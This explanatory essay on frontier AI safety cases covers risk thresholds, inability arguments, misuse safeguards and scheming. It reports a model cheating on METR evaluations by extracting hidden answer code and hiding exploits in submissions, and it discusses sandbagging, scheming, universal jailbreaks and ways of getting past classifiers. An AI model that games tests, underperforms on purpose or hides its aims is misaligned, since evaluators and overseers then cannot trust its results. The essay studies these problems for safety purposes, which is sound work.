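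In 2025, Anthropic's policy similarly said that safeguards should bring risk to "acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is organised around industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports. These reports need not conclude that a model is safe enough.

None of these phrases contains a number. A writer who uses one should at least explain what result would have been unacceptable, because otherwise a reviewer has nothing to check the evidence against.

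### Standards that depend on competitors

Some policies let a company's safety standard depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards "more protective". Google DeepMind's framework lets the company judge its security adequate if, for example, it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities.

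Anthropic's safety policy has included an appendix on commitments related to competitors since at least *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains the company's view that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. It now recommends some of these measures to the whole industry instead, including a demanding level of protection against theft of model weights. It also promises to match rivals' mitigations when they are more effective and cost about the same. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing mitigations.

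The case for a lower standard is strongest for misuse. Suppose a rival already offers an equally capable hacking model with no safeguards. Criminals can use that model, so a second company that blocks hacking requests prevents little crime, while security researchers lose a useful tool. If the second company also loses customers, it may have less influence over how the industry develops.

This reasoning doesn't extend to harm that a model causes on its own. If a rival's model might escape its developer's control, releasing another that might do so adds a second danger. Even for misuse, the reasoning justifies a lower standard only while the rival's model is available without safeguards. If the rival adds them, the company that lowered its standard may be offering the easiest model to misuse.

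Koessler and colleagues warn against counting systems that competitors are expected to release, because each company could then behave recklessly on the assumption that the others will. OpenAI's clause avoids the worst form of this by requiring that the rival has already released its system. But ten companies could each lower their safeguards in response and argue that their own change added little risk. Staying "more protective" than the least careful company is also a weak promise if that company has almost no safeguards. A rule that only requires a company to match others' security is weaker still, because every company passes if they are all equally insecure.

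Anthropic's promise to match better mitigations avoids these problems, since a rival's behaviour can only raise the standard. Its weak point is the condition about cost, which Anthropic would presumably judge for itself.

A developer that relies on a rival's behaviour to justify a lower standard should estimate in its safety case both the risk its model would pose if the rival didn't exist and the risk the model adds given that the rival does. It should also name the rival's system and reopen the case when that system changes. Reviewers could then see how much of the argument depends on the rival being careless.

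### Who should set the standard

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves what counts as safe enough. At OpenAI, for example, leadership makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Developers know their models best, but they profit from releasing them, and most of the people who might be harmed have no say. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators typically set the objectives where the law requires safety cases. If a developer sets its own objectives, they want reviewers to assess that choice as well as the evidence.

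Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to decide what counts as safe enough, although they encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now. Regulators also have information that developers lack, including intelligence about malicious groups and weaknesses in society's defences. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, so a good risk estimate needs information from both.

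A regulator would still have to choose a numerical limit. Some have looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, but most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Few have systematically weighed costs and benefits. Maritime regulators did so by using aviation to work out how much benefit should accompany each expected death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it can miss benefits such as scientific discoveries. Comparisons with driving are also flawed, because drivers choose to drive, while the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never have used AI.

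Public consultation could help with these value judgements, and US nuclear regulators have used it when setting their safety goals. European and Californian rules already require large developers to define their own thresholds, but a separate threshold for each developer leaves nobody responsible for the combined risk of fifty models. A national regulator could limit the total risk from models offered in its country. People there could still die in an attack planned with a model offered elsewhere, so an effective limit would need agreement between countries.

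## Arguing that the model lacks a dangerous capability

A developer that can show its model is too weak to cause a given harm doesn't have to prove that safeguards work or that the model behaves well. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote out this inability argument in full for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They present the template as a proof of concept and warn that some of its claims could be false for a real model.

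### The cyber template, step by step

The safety case has to show that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable", because they think linking test scores to a numerical limit would suggest a precision nobody can yet achieve.

Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Because developers can't test a model on attacks nobody has thought of, they instead show that they will watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could come too fast for these measures to prevent it, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

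For conventional attacks the developer can run tests, and the argument has five steps.

| Step | Claim | Support | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The list of attackers, methods and targets includes the easiest ways to do serious harm | Earlier research, outside review | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails these tasks can't give the attacker real help | Trials with people of known skill, expert estimates | The developer may pick tasks its model does badly on |
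| Test settings | The tests cover the ways an attacker would use the model | Expert review | An attacker might build an agent that the testers didn't try |
| Results | The model scored below the threshold | Scores, independent checks for errors | The scoring may be wrong |
| Elicitation | The testers brought out the model's full ability | Records of what they tried, further training | Attackers may have better data, or the model may underperform on purpose |

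In the template's main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has $1,000 and several weeks. The target is critical national infrastructure, such as the power or water supply. The model gives the attacker "uplift" if it lets them perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. One set tests whether the model can discover security flaws, and another whether it can exploit them. The developer runs the tests automatically, with a person on hand to give hints or adjust the model's tools. The developer needs to show that the model scored no higher than apprentices do.

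Suppose that apprentices solve 15 of 50 tasks, the model solves 9, and a data analyst with a search engine solves 5. The model passes because it scores below the apprentices. But the analyst and the model together might solve 14 even if neither helps the other, and a few good hints could take them past 15. The choice of test setting therefore matters. A trial of people using the model would measure their combined performance directly, but such trials are expensive and hard to run well.

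The definition of uplift is also limited to skill. A model that let each attacker attack a thousand targets at once, without increasing any attacker's skill, would show no uplift under this definition. Goemans and colleagues list this as a gap for later work.

### Whether the tasks stand for the real harm

Proxy tasks only need to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that solves all of them may still be of little use to a criminal, but its developer can no longer cite them as evidence that it is safe.

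In biology, a model's test scores can be a poor guide to how much it helps people in practice. Language models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether they also help people with little laboratory experience do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

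For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no written protocols and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant succeeded at all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

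Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The group with AI did better on several other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the planned ones, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

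A developer can't use this trial to claim that the models gave novices no help. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Detecting a 10% increase, the amount each developer tolerated in the previous section's baseline example, would take about 18,000 people in each group.

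The trial is better evidence that high scores on written tests exaggerate what novices can do with a model. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

Testing only the easiest risk models gives less reassurance about experts. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least those risk models, since an AI that can't help with them is unlikely to be dangerous in others. But Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot an AI's mistakes and ask it better questions, while novices may not be able to. If so, an AI that is useless to a data analyst could still help a professional hacker, and a safety case that tested only the analyst's situation would miss the danger.

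### Whether the testers brought out the model's full ability

A low score can mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Goemans and colleagues base the amount of testing effort required on how skilled the attacker is. To show that a model would not help a sophisticated group, testers should try many prompts, give the model tools, and fine-tune it on examples of successful attempts. They should stop only when no known technique is likely to improve the model's performance much. Less effort may be enough if the attacker is an amateur, although amateurs can download tools built by more skilled people.

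Even thorough testers may lack resources that some attackers have. For example, a government might train the model on a private collection of software flaws. The template accounts for this by setting the threshold low enough that an attacker somewhat better equipped than the testers would still not get dangerous help.

Sandbagging, where the model underperforms on purpose, is harder to rule out. Training the model further on examples of success gives some protection, because it would be hard for a model to keep hiding an ability through that training. This fails if the examples are poor or the model doesn't generalise from them. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought models of the time were very unlikely to sandbag, and considered sandbagging less relevant to misuse. It matters much more for a claim that a model is unable to scheme.

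The trial by Hong and colleagues also had elicitation problems. Participants received only four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped, but skilled prompting might have.

How testers score the results can matter just as much. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts:

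| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure but does not consider any of these numbers robust. Counting it as failure makes sense when measuring how much useful work the model does. But an inability argument depends on what the model could do, and a run in which it cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Some of the cheating also took skill, as when the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face. If a developer marked that as a failure in a cyber evaluation, a successful hack would count as evidence that the model lacks hacking ability.

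METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below High, a lower level than Critical. Both conclusions may well be right, but the time-horizon test contributed little to them. Relying on the trend is also awkward, because one purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether it has departed from the trend.

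### Whether the result will last

A model that fails the tasks at release may pass them a year later with better tools. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards, where people report their best results with existing models. Some improvements will never appear there because their inventors keep them secret, so the developer again needs a cautious threshold.

Evidence from trials with human participants goes out of date especially fast. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared six months later. Hong and colleagues point out that by then, newer biology tools made significantly fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences. Such errors were one of the weaknesses that had held participants back. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. A developer can repeat automated tests every month, but those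 tests have the least certain connection to real harm.

### Where the argument has run out

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, about seven months before it rated Astra Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

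Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system.

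It is easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't, because one working attack is enough. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because its definition requires "many" systems and the expert-led attacks OpenAI describes involved one browser and one operating system. It chose the more cautious reading, so a cyber case for Astra now has to depend on safeguards.

Companies have mostly stopped arguing that their models lack dangerous biological weapons capabilities, even without a demonstration that the models have them. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High for biological and chemical risk. In its online summaries of recent system cards, Anthropic (2026) treats even Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, as having reached its CB-1 threshold. A model at this threshold could significantly help someone with a basic technical background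 make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model has passed the threshold.

That admission fits the biology trial, which neither established a danger nor ruled one out. A developer in this position can no longer make an inability argument, even if the true risk is small.

### Where Anthropic still makes it

Anthropic still claims that its models lack the capabilities that define its higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. It released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and judged that the model had not crossed this threshold. Anthropic first compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, which it had already placed below CB-2, and found that the two performed about equally well across its tests. Expert red-teamers then checked whether Opus 5.5 had overcome the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the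 threshold.

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 can't substitute for scarce human expertise. The model struggled to produce original ideas. It sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on the abstracts of papers, and it made errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice.

How convincing this is depends on the definition of CB-2, which Anthropic changed in version 3.3 of its safety policy. According to ConductAtlas' record of the change, *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 called this a clarification. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to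 reach and that the policy itself calls the change a revision.

The objection is sound, and it affects how much the red team's findings prove. The findings support the new claim, because a model that makes mistakes only an expert would notice can't replace the expert. They are much weaker evidence for the old claim, because a team with its own experts could catch the mistakes and use the rest of the model's output. In June 2026 Anthropic said that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Opus 5.5 is probably at least as capable, since Mythos 5.1 did modestly better than Mythos 5 on the automated tests. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have found it difficult to place Opus 5.5 below the threshold.

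Anthropic assesses smaller models by comparing them with larger ones. Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so Anthropic infers that it is also below CB-2, and it reasons similarly about Haiku 5.5. This is efficient, but a model that is weaker overall can be stronger at a relevant skill. For example, Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic answers that Haiku struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. Such comparisons need specific checks like this one, but Anthropic tested Haiku's biological and chemical abilities only with automated tests, without the human experts and participants it uses for frontier models.

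Anthropic relies less on the inability claim for Opus 5.5 than for its smaller models. It restricts access to Opus 5.5's biology research abilities that could be used for harm, even though it considers the model below CB-2. It released Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with narrower safeguards, partly because it judged them well below Opus 5.5 in this area. If that judgement is wrong, these two models have fewer other protections in place.

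Anthropic's argument about AI research is closer to the template. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would reach 85%. A reviewer can dispute the 85% but can see what result would have changed the conclusion. The summary gives no such figure for novel weapons. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an unsigned outside summary of the system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, suggests a likely reason. It reports that Mythos Preview had already reached the top of many concrete tests, so Anthropic relied more on judgement.

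A developer that relies on judgement can still set a threshold by writing down, before red-teaming begins, what finding would cross it. For example, specialists could review twenty research plans, some written by the model and some by leading researchers, without knowing who wrote each one. The threshold would be crossed if they rated the model's plans as highly as the researchers' plans.

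## Arguing that safeguards prevent misuse

Once a developer accepts that its model could help someone cause a catastrophe, it has to show that its safeguards will prevent this. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also distinguishes safety cases about misuse that rely on a model's limited capabilities from those that rely on mitigations. Researchers have sketched safeguard arguments for models that might be misaligned too, but the example here concerns human attackers and comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025).

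The imaginary developer offers an AI assistant over the internet. Tests have shown that without safeguards the assistant would give real help to a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that the safeguarded assistant keeps the expected harm it adds each year, measured in deaths for instance, below some threshold. That threshold should match the risk from a weaker model that needs no such safeguards.

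The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, and separate AI classifiers check every request and answer. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to return. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks and updates its models every 24 hours to block known jailbreaks.

### Measuring the effort needed to get past the safeguards

Specialists write a set of harmful requests that cover the steps leading to harm, and red-teamers try to get the safeguarded model to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The scores produce a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer then combines and extrapolates the curves.

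Account bans would keep interrupting red-teamers' work. The developer therefore tells them when they would have been banned, lets them carry on, and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time, and experts adjust it for illegal methods the team can't use.

The curves are useful only if real attackers would need at least as long. That requires four things:

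- The requests represent what attackers would ask.
- The safeguards in use are at least as strong as the ones in the test.
- The red-teamers are more skilled than the average novice, have similar resources and want to succeed.
- The model behaves in the test as it does in use.

To keep red-teamers motivated, the developer pays bonuses for success and gives them no shares in the company. They can attempt the requests in any order, and starting with the easy ones makes the estimate more cautious.

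But hours of human work may be a poor measure of the effort an attacker needs. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human bounty entry in all 24 comparisons. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes took weeks to months. A novice probably can't build such a system, but if a similar tool became available, curves based on human hours would overstate how hard misuse is. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to have every resource that attackers have, but the developer has to find out what those resources are.

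### Turning effort into a risk estimate

The next step is a model of the attackers. Experts estimate how many attempts occur each year (a), how much harm a successful one does on average (D), how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and how the chance of success p(t) grows with the time t they spend. Then:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) describes how attackers differ in patience, so the integral is the average chance of success across all of them. The developer calculates the expected harm once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds. (For the world without the assistant, the paper's printed formula uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a slip, because it would make the added risk zero or negative.)

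The red team's results provide an estimate of how much time the safeguards add to an attack. In an invented example, a novice needs 60 answers to reach a 1% chance of success and can use ten a week, which takes six weeks with an unprotected assistant. If getting 60 answers past the safeguards takes another 20 weeks, the novice reaches 1% only after 26 weeks. The safeguards reduce risk to the extent that attackers give up before then.

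The calculation rests on six assumptions:

- No attack succeeds with less than two weeks' work.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
- Attackers ask the safeguarded assistant the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unprotected one.
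- Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative. That looks hard for the fourth, because an assistant might lead more people to try, or help someone who would have succeeded anyway to do more damage. The developer would have to raise its estimates of a and D to allow for this, but would have little evidence about how much to raise them.

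### An invented example

A simpler model with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a hundred people a year attempt a harmful act, and the success rate is 0.1% for those without AI help and 1% for those with unrestricted help. This model ignores time and assumes that safeguards completely deny help to some attackers and don't restrict the rest at all.

| Situation | Share denied help | Expected successes per year |
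|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 0.1 |
| Safeguards work | 95% | 0.145 |
| Attackers share a bypass | 20% | 0.82 |
| No safeguards | 0% | 1.0 |

While the safeguards work, the model adds 0.045 successes per year, or about one every 22 years. With a shared bypass, it adds 0.72 per year, 16 times as many.

The number of added successes equals the number of attempts, times the share of attempts that get help, times how much that help raises the chance of success. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the "safeguards work" case. The ranges are also invented.

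| Input | Range | Successes added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 to 1,000 | 0.0045 to 0.45 |
| Share denied help | 99% down to 20% | 0.009 to 0.72 |
| Chance of success with help | 0.2% to 5% | 0.005 to 0.245 |
| Chance of success without help | 0.5% down to 0.01% | 0.025 to 0.05 |

Varying the share of attempts denied help produces the highest risk estimate, and this share can change within a day if someone posts a bypass online. The same proportional change in the number of attempts matters about as much, but that number is less likely to jump overnight. The chance of success without help hardly affects the risk the model adds, although it accounts for most of the total risk while the safeguards work.

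Nobody knows even roughly how many attempts there are. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic identified about 35 potentially concerning biology research efforts in 30 days. At 35 new efforts a month, there would be about 420 a year. But Anthropic couldn't tell whether the people involved intended harm, and those in its case studies were working scientists. If one in a hundred efforts were intended to cause harm, there would be about four attempts a year, plus any that Anthropic missed.

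The success rates are also poorly known. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to show whether AI models raised or lowered novices' success at laboratory tasks.

A developer can measure the share denied help more directly, but only for its own product. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, when Claude rejected prompts, one intermediary platform sent them to other companies' more permissive models. A developer would count those users as denied help, even if they got it elsewhere. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later regained access under new identities. The safeguards seem to have worked better in another case. Classifiers kept a bird flu researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave only limited help.

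### Keeping the estimate current

The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. After release, red-teamers keep looking for weaknesses, including ones that other people have published. If they find that the risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards within a month or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

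To check whether a month is fast enough, the developer simulates the worst case, in which a jailbreak that works on every request suddenly appears. Attackers still need time to finish their projects, so risk doesn't jump immediately. With the paper's example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold.

The simulation cautiously assumes that an assistant whose safeguards have failed is as dangerous as an unprotected one. It also assumes that an attacker's further progress depends only on the assistant and the progress already made. The riskiest assumption is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse or when they start. News of a working jailbreak might attract people who had been put off by the effort.

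The method suits harmful projects that are slow and require many answers from the assistant. If someone could cause the harm within days, or after a handful of answers, a one-month response would come too late, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. They call their attacker model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Much of the evidence in their safety case is "expert assessment", including the evidence that the assistant can't raise risk by any other route. The method's main benefit may be that developers must write down the guesses their conclusion depends on.

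### The UK principles for testing safeguards

Clymer and colleagues built their example on a five-step process from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. A developer should:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that limit what users can get from the system, those that limit who can use it, and those that keep the other safeguards effective.
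3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting or checking it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outside reviewers.

These steps would catch a developer that tested its safeguards only once, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. The AI Security Institute acknowledged this gap in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents the safety case by Clymer and colleagues as one way to set thresholds. The institute expected to update the principles, but it still presented the original five steps in July 2026.

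*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI technical report, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare between models. It recommends that companies use shared benchmarks, publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests, and assess each version of a product separately, since one model may have different safeguards on different platforms. The lack of a standard has affected officials too. When Anthropic released its Fable model to the public in 2026, officials feared that people could get around its safeguards and had to improvise a response, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

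### Anthropic's account of its ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic first activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Its policy required protection against "persistent attempts to misuse" the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic declined to quantify this requirement because it lacked solid real-world statistics. Instead, it committed to identifying the most likely routes to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way.

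The argument assumes that an attacker without expertise needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. The main danger is then a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field and still yields detailed, accurate answers. Anthropic uses several layers of protection:

- Classifiers block dangerous requests and answers as they occur.
- Slower, more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks afterwards.
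- Staff vet any customer who needs access without the blocking classifiers.
- A bounty programme pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.
- Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.

The strongest evidence came from a public contest against earlier classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four got past them on all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. But if one of them had published their method, others could have repeated it in less time, so the bounty and the speed of repair matter as much as the average time. Anthropic found that retraining on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. It also warned that its production classifiers were smaller than the ones in the contest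 and might be less robust.

Anthropic also tested how useful a successful jailbreak would be. It divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. The group with an unprotected model did significantly better than the group with only the internet, but the group using a jailbreak on a protected model did not, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic cautions against assuming that other jailbreaks are equally weak.

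In the report's one rough estimate, Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In the invented example, if only 20% of attackers were denied help on those days, expected successes would average 0.21 to 0.28 per year instead of 0.145. That range may be too high, because an attacker who needs months of help gains little from one day with a working jailbreak. It may also be too low, because an attacker might get a usable plan that day and carry it out without further help. Anthropic thought the second possibility less likely but was not confident, and provisionally left such attacks out of its main analysis.

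*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post comparing several developers, called Anthropic's evidence decent "but not a full valid safety case". That seems fair, because Anthropic's report sets out an argument and many of its weaknesses but never specifies how much remaining risk would have been too much.

### How the ASL-3 argument has fared

In 2026, Anthropic looked back on ASL-3 and concluded that the standard had proved feasible. It also noted that some other companies had adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic now continues to make the argument in its risk reports.

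*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a serious gap that the August 2026 report revealed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these contractors, often without checks that could stop the kind of attacker the safeguards were meant for. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

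The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so nobody could see the problem in the monitoring data. Anthropic later had one of its models search every message the contractors had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming.

The 2025 report said that a period without working classifiers would be somewhat worse than one with a universal jailbreak, and that Anthropic expected such periods to be rare. One began that same month and lasted eleven months for this group of users. The contest could not have revealed this because it tested how well the classifiers worked, not whether they were switched on. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the claim that safeguards will stay in place rests on the developer's policies and on the belief that outsiders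 are unlikely to remove them. A stronger case would add a routine check, such as sending harmless test requests, which the classifiers should block, through every route by which people can reach the model.

Safeguards can also block harmless requests, which pushes developers to loosen them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests its classifiers blocked on Fable 5 by about 85%, while still blocking work that could be used for good or harm, such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define allowed content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier, then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests. The change may have reduced safety only slightly if most of the previously blocked requests were harmless. But the retrained classifier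 is a new safeguard, so measurements of how many hours people needed to defeat the old one don't automatically apply to it.

### When the weights are public

These arguments assume that the developer keeps control of the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computers without the developer's classifiers, identity checks or bans. Users can also train the model further, which may remove its refusals. The developer can't recall the copies, so a one-month response policy is useless. Anyone who steals the weights can avoid the safeguards in the same way. A safeguard case for a closed model therefore needs a separate argument that the weights are secure, which the UK principles don't cover.

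The developer can still try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, either by filtering the training data or by removing the knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls such measures "capability limitation" in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) and distinguishes them from other safeguards. Clymer and colleagues consider it an open question how well filtering works, because much dangerous knowledge also has harmless uses, and they report that researchers have circumvented current unlearning methods. A developer relying on either method would be making an inability argument, and its tests should include having people try to restore the missing knowledge through further training.

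Suppose that in the invented example, filtering lowers the chance that an attempt with help will succeed from 1% to 0.5%. With no other safeguards, the expected number of successes is 0.5 per year, which is half the figure for an unfiltered model but more than three times that for a closed model with working safeguards.

Some developers might argue instead that open models help society resist attacks, for instance by helping defenders find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. Clymer and colleagues leave this argument out of their safety case, but explain how it would fit their attacker model. Better defences reduce either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it does. In the invented example, with no filtering, defences would have to cut the success rate from 1% to 0.1% to return the total to its level without the model. The developer would also have to show that the release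 causes the improvement, since defenders could get much of the same help from a closed model.

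## Arguing that the model will not cause harm of its own accord

User bans, identity checks and request filters offer little protection when the model itself is the source of danger. An AI agent doing research inside a company could falsify its results without a user asking it to. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it won't, because a model with harmful aims would have reason to behave well while people were watching.

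Anthropic has called complete safety cases about misaligned models "uncharted territory for the field". After the company's first sabotage risk report, Bowman (2025) wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the usual combination of capability, alignment and control arguments was inadequate for current models.

### Ability, intention and harm

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk from scheming into three probabilities:

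P(catastrophe through scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it does)

By scheming they mean that a model strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend and hides this from them. Each argument a developer can make lowers one of the three probabilities:

| Argument | Probability it lowers | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming inability | The model can scheme | It can't reason well enough about its situation and its overseers |
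| Harm inability | Unacceptable outcome | It is too weak to do serious harm, even with no safeguards |
| Harm control | Unacceptable outcome | Safeguards hold even if the model tries to defeat them |
| Alignment | The model will scheme | Tests would expose scheming, or training is unlikely to produce it |

Balesni and colleagues think the first three arguments could be foundations for a safety case, but they treat alignment only as extra support. They saw little agreement on how to make a strong alignment argument, or whether one is possible.

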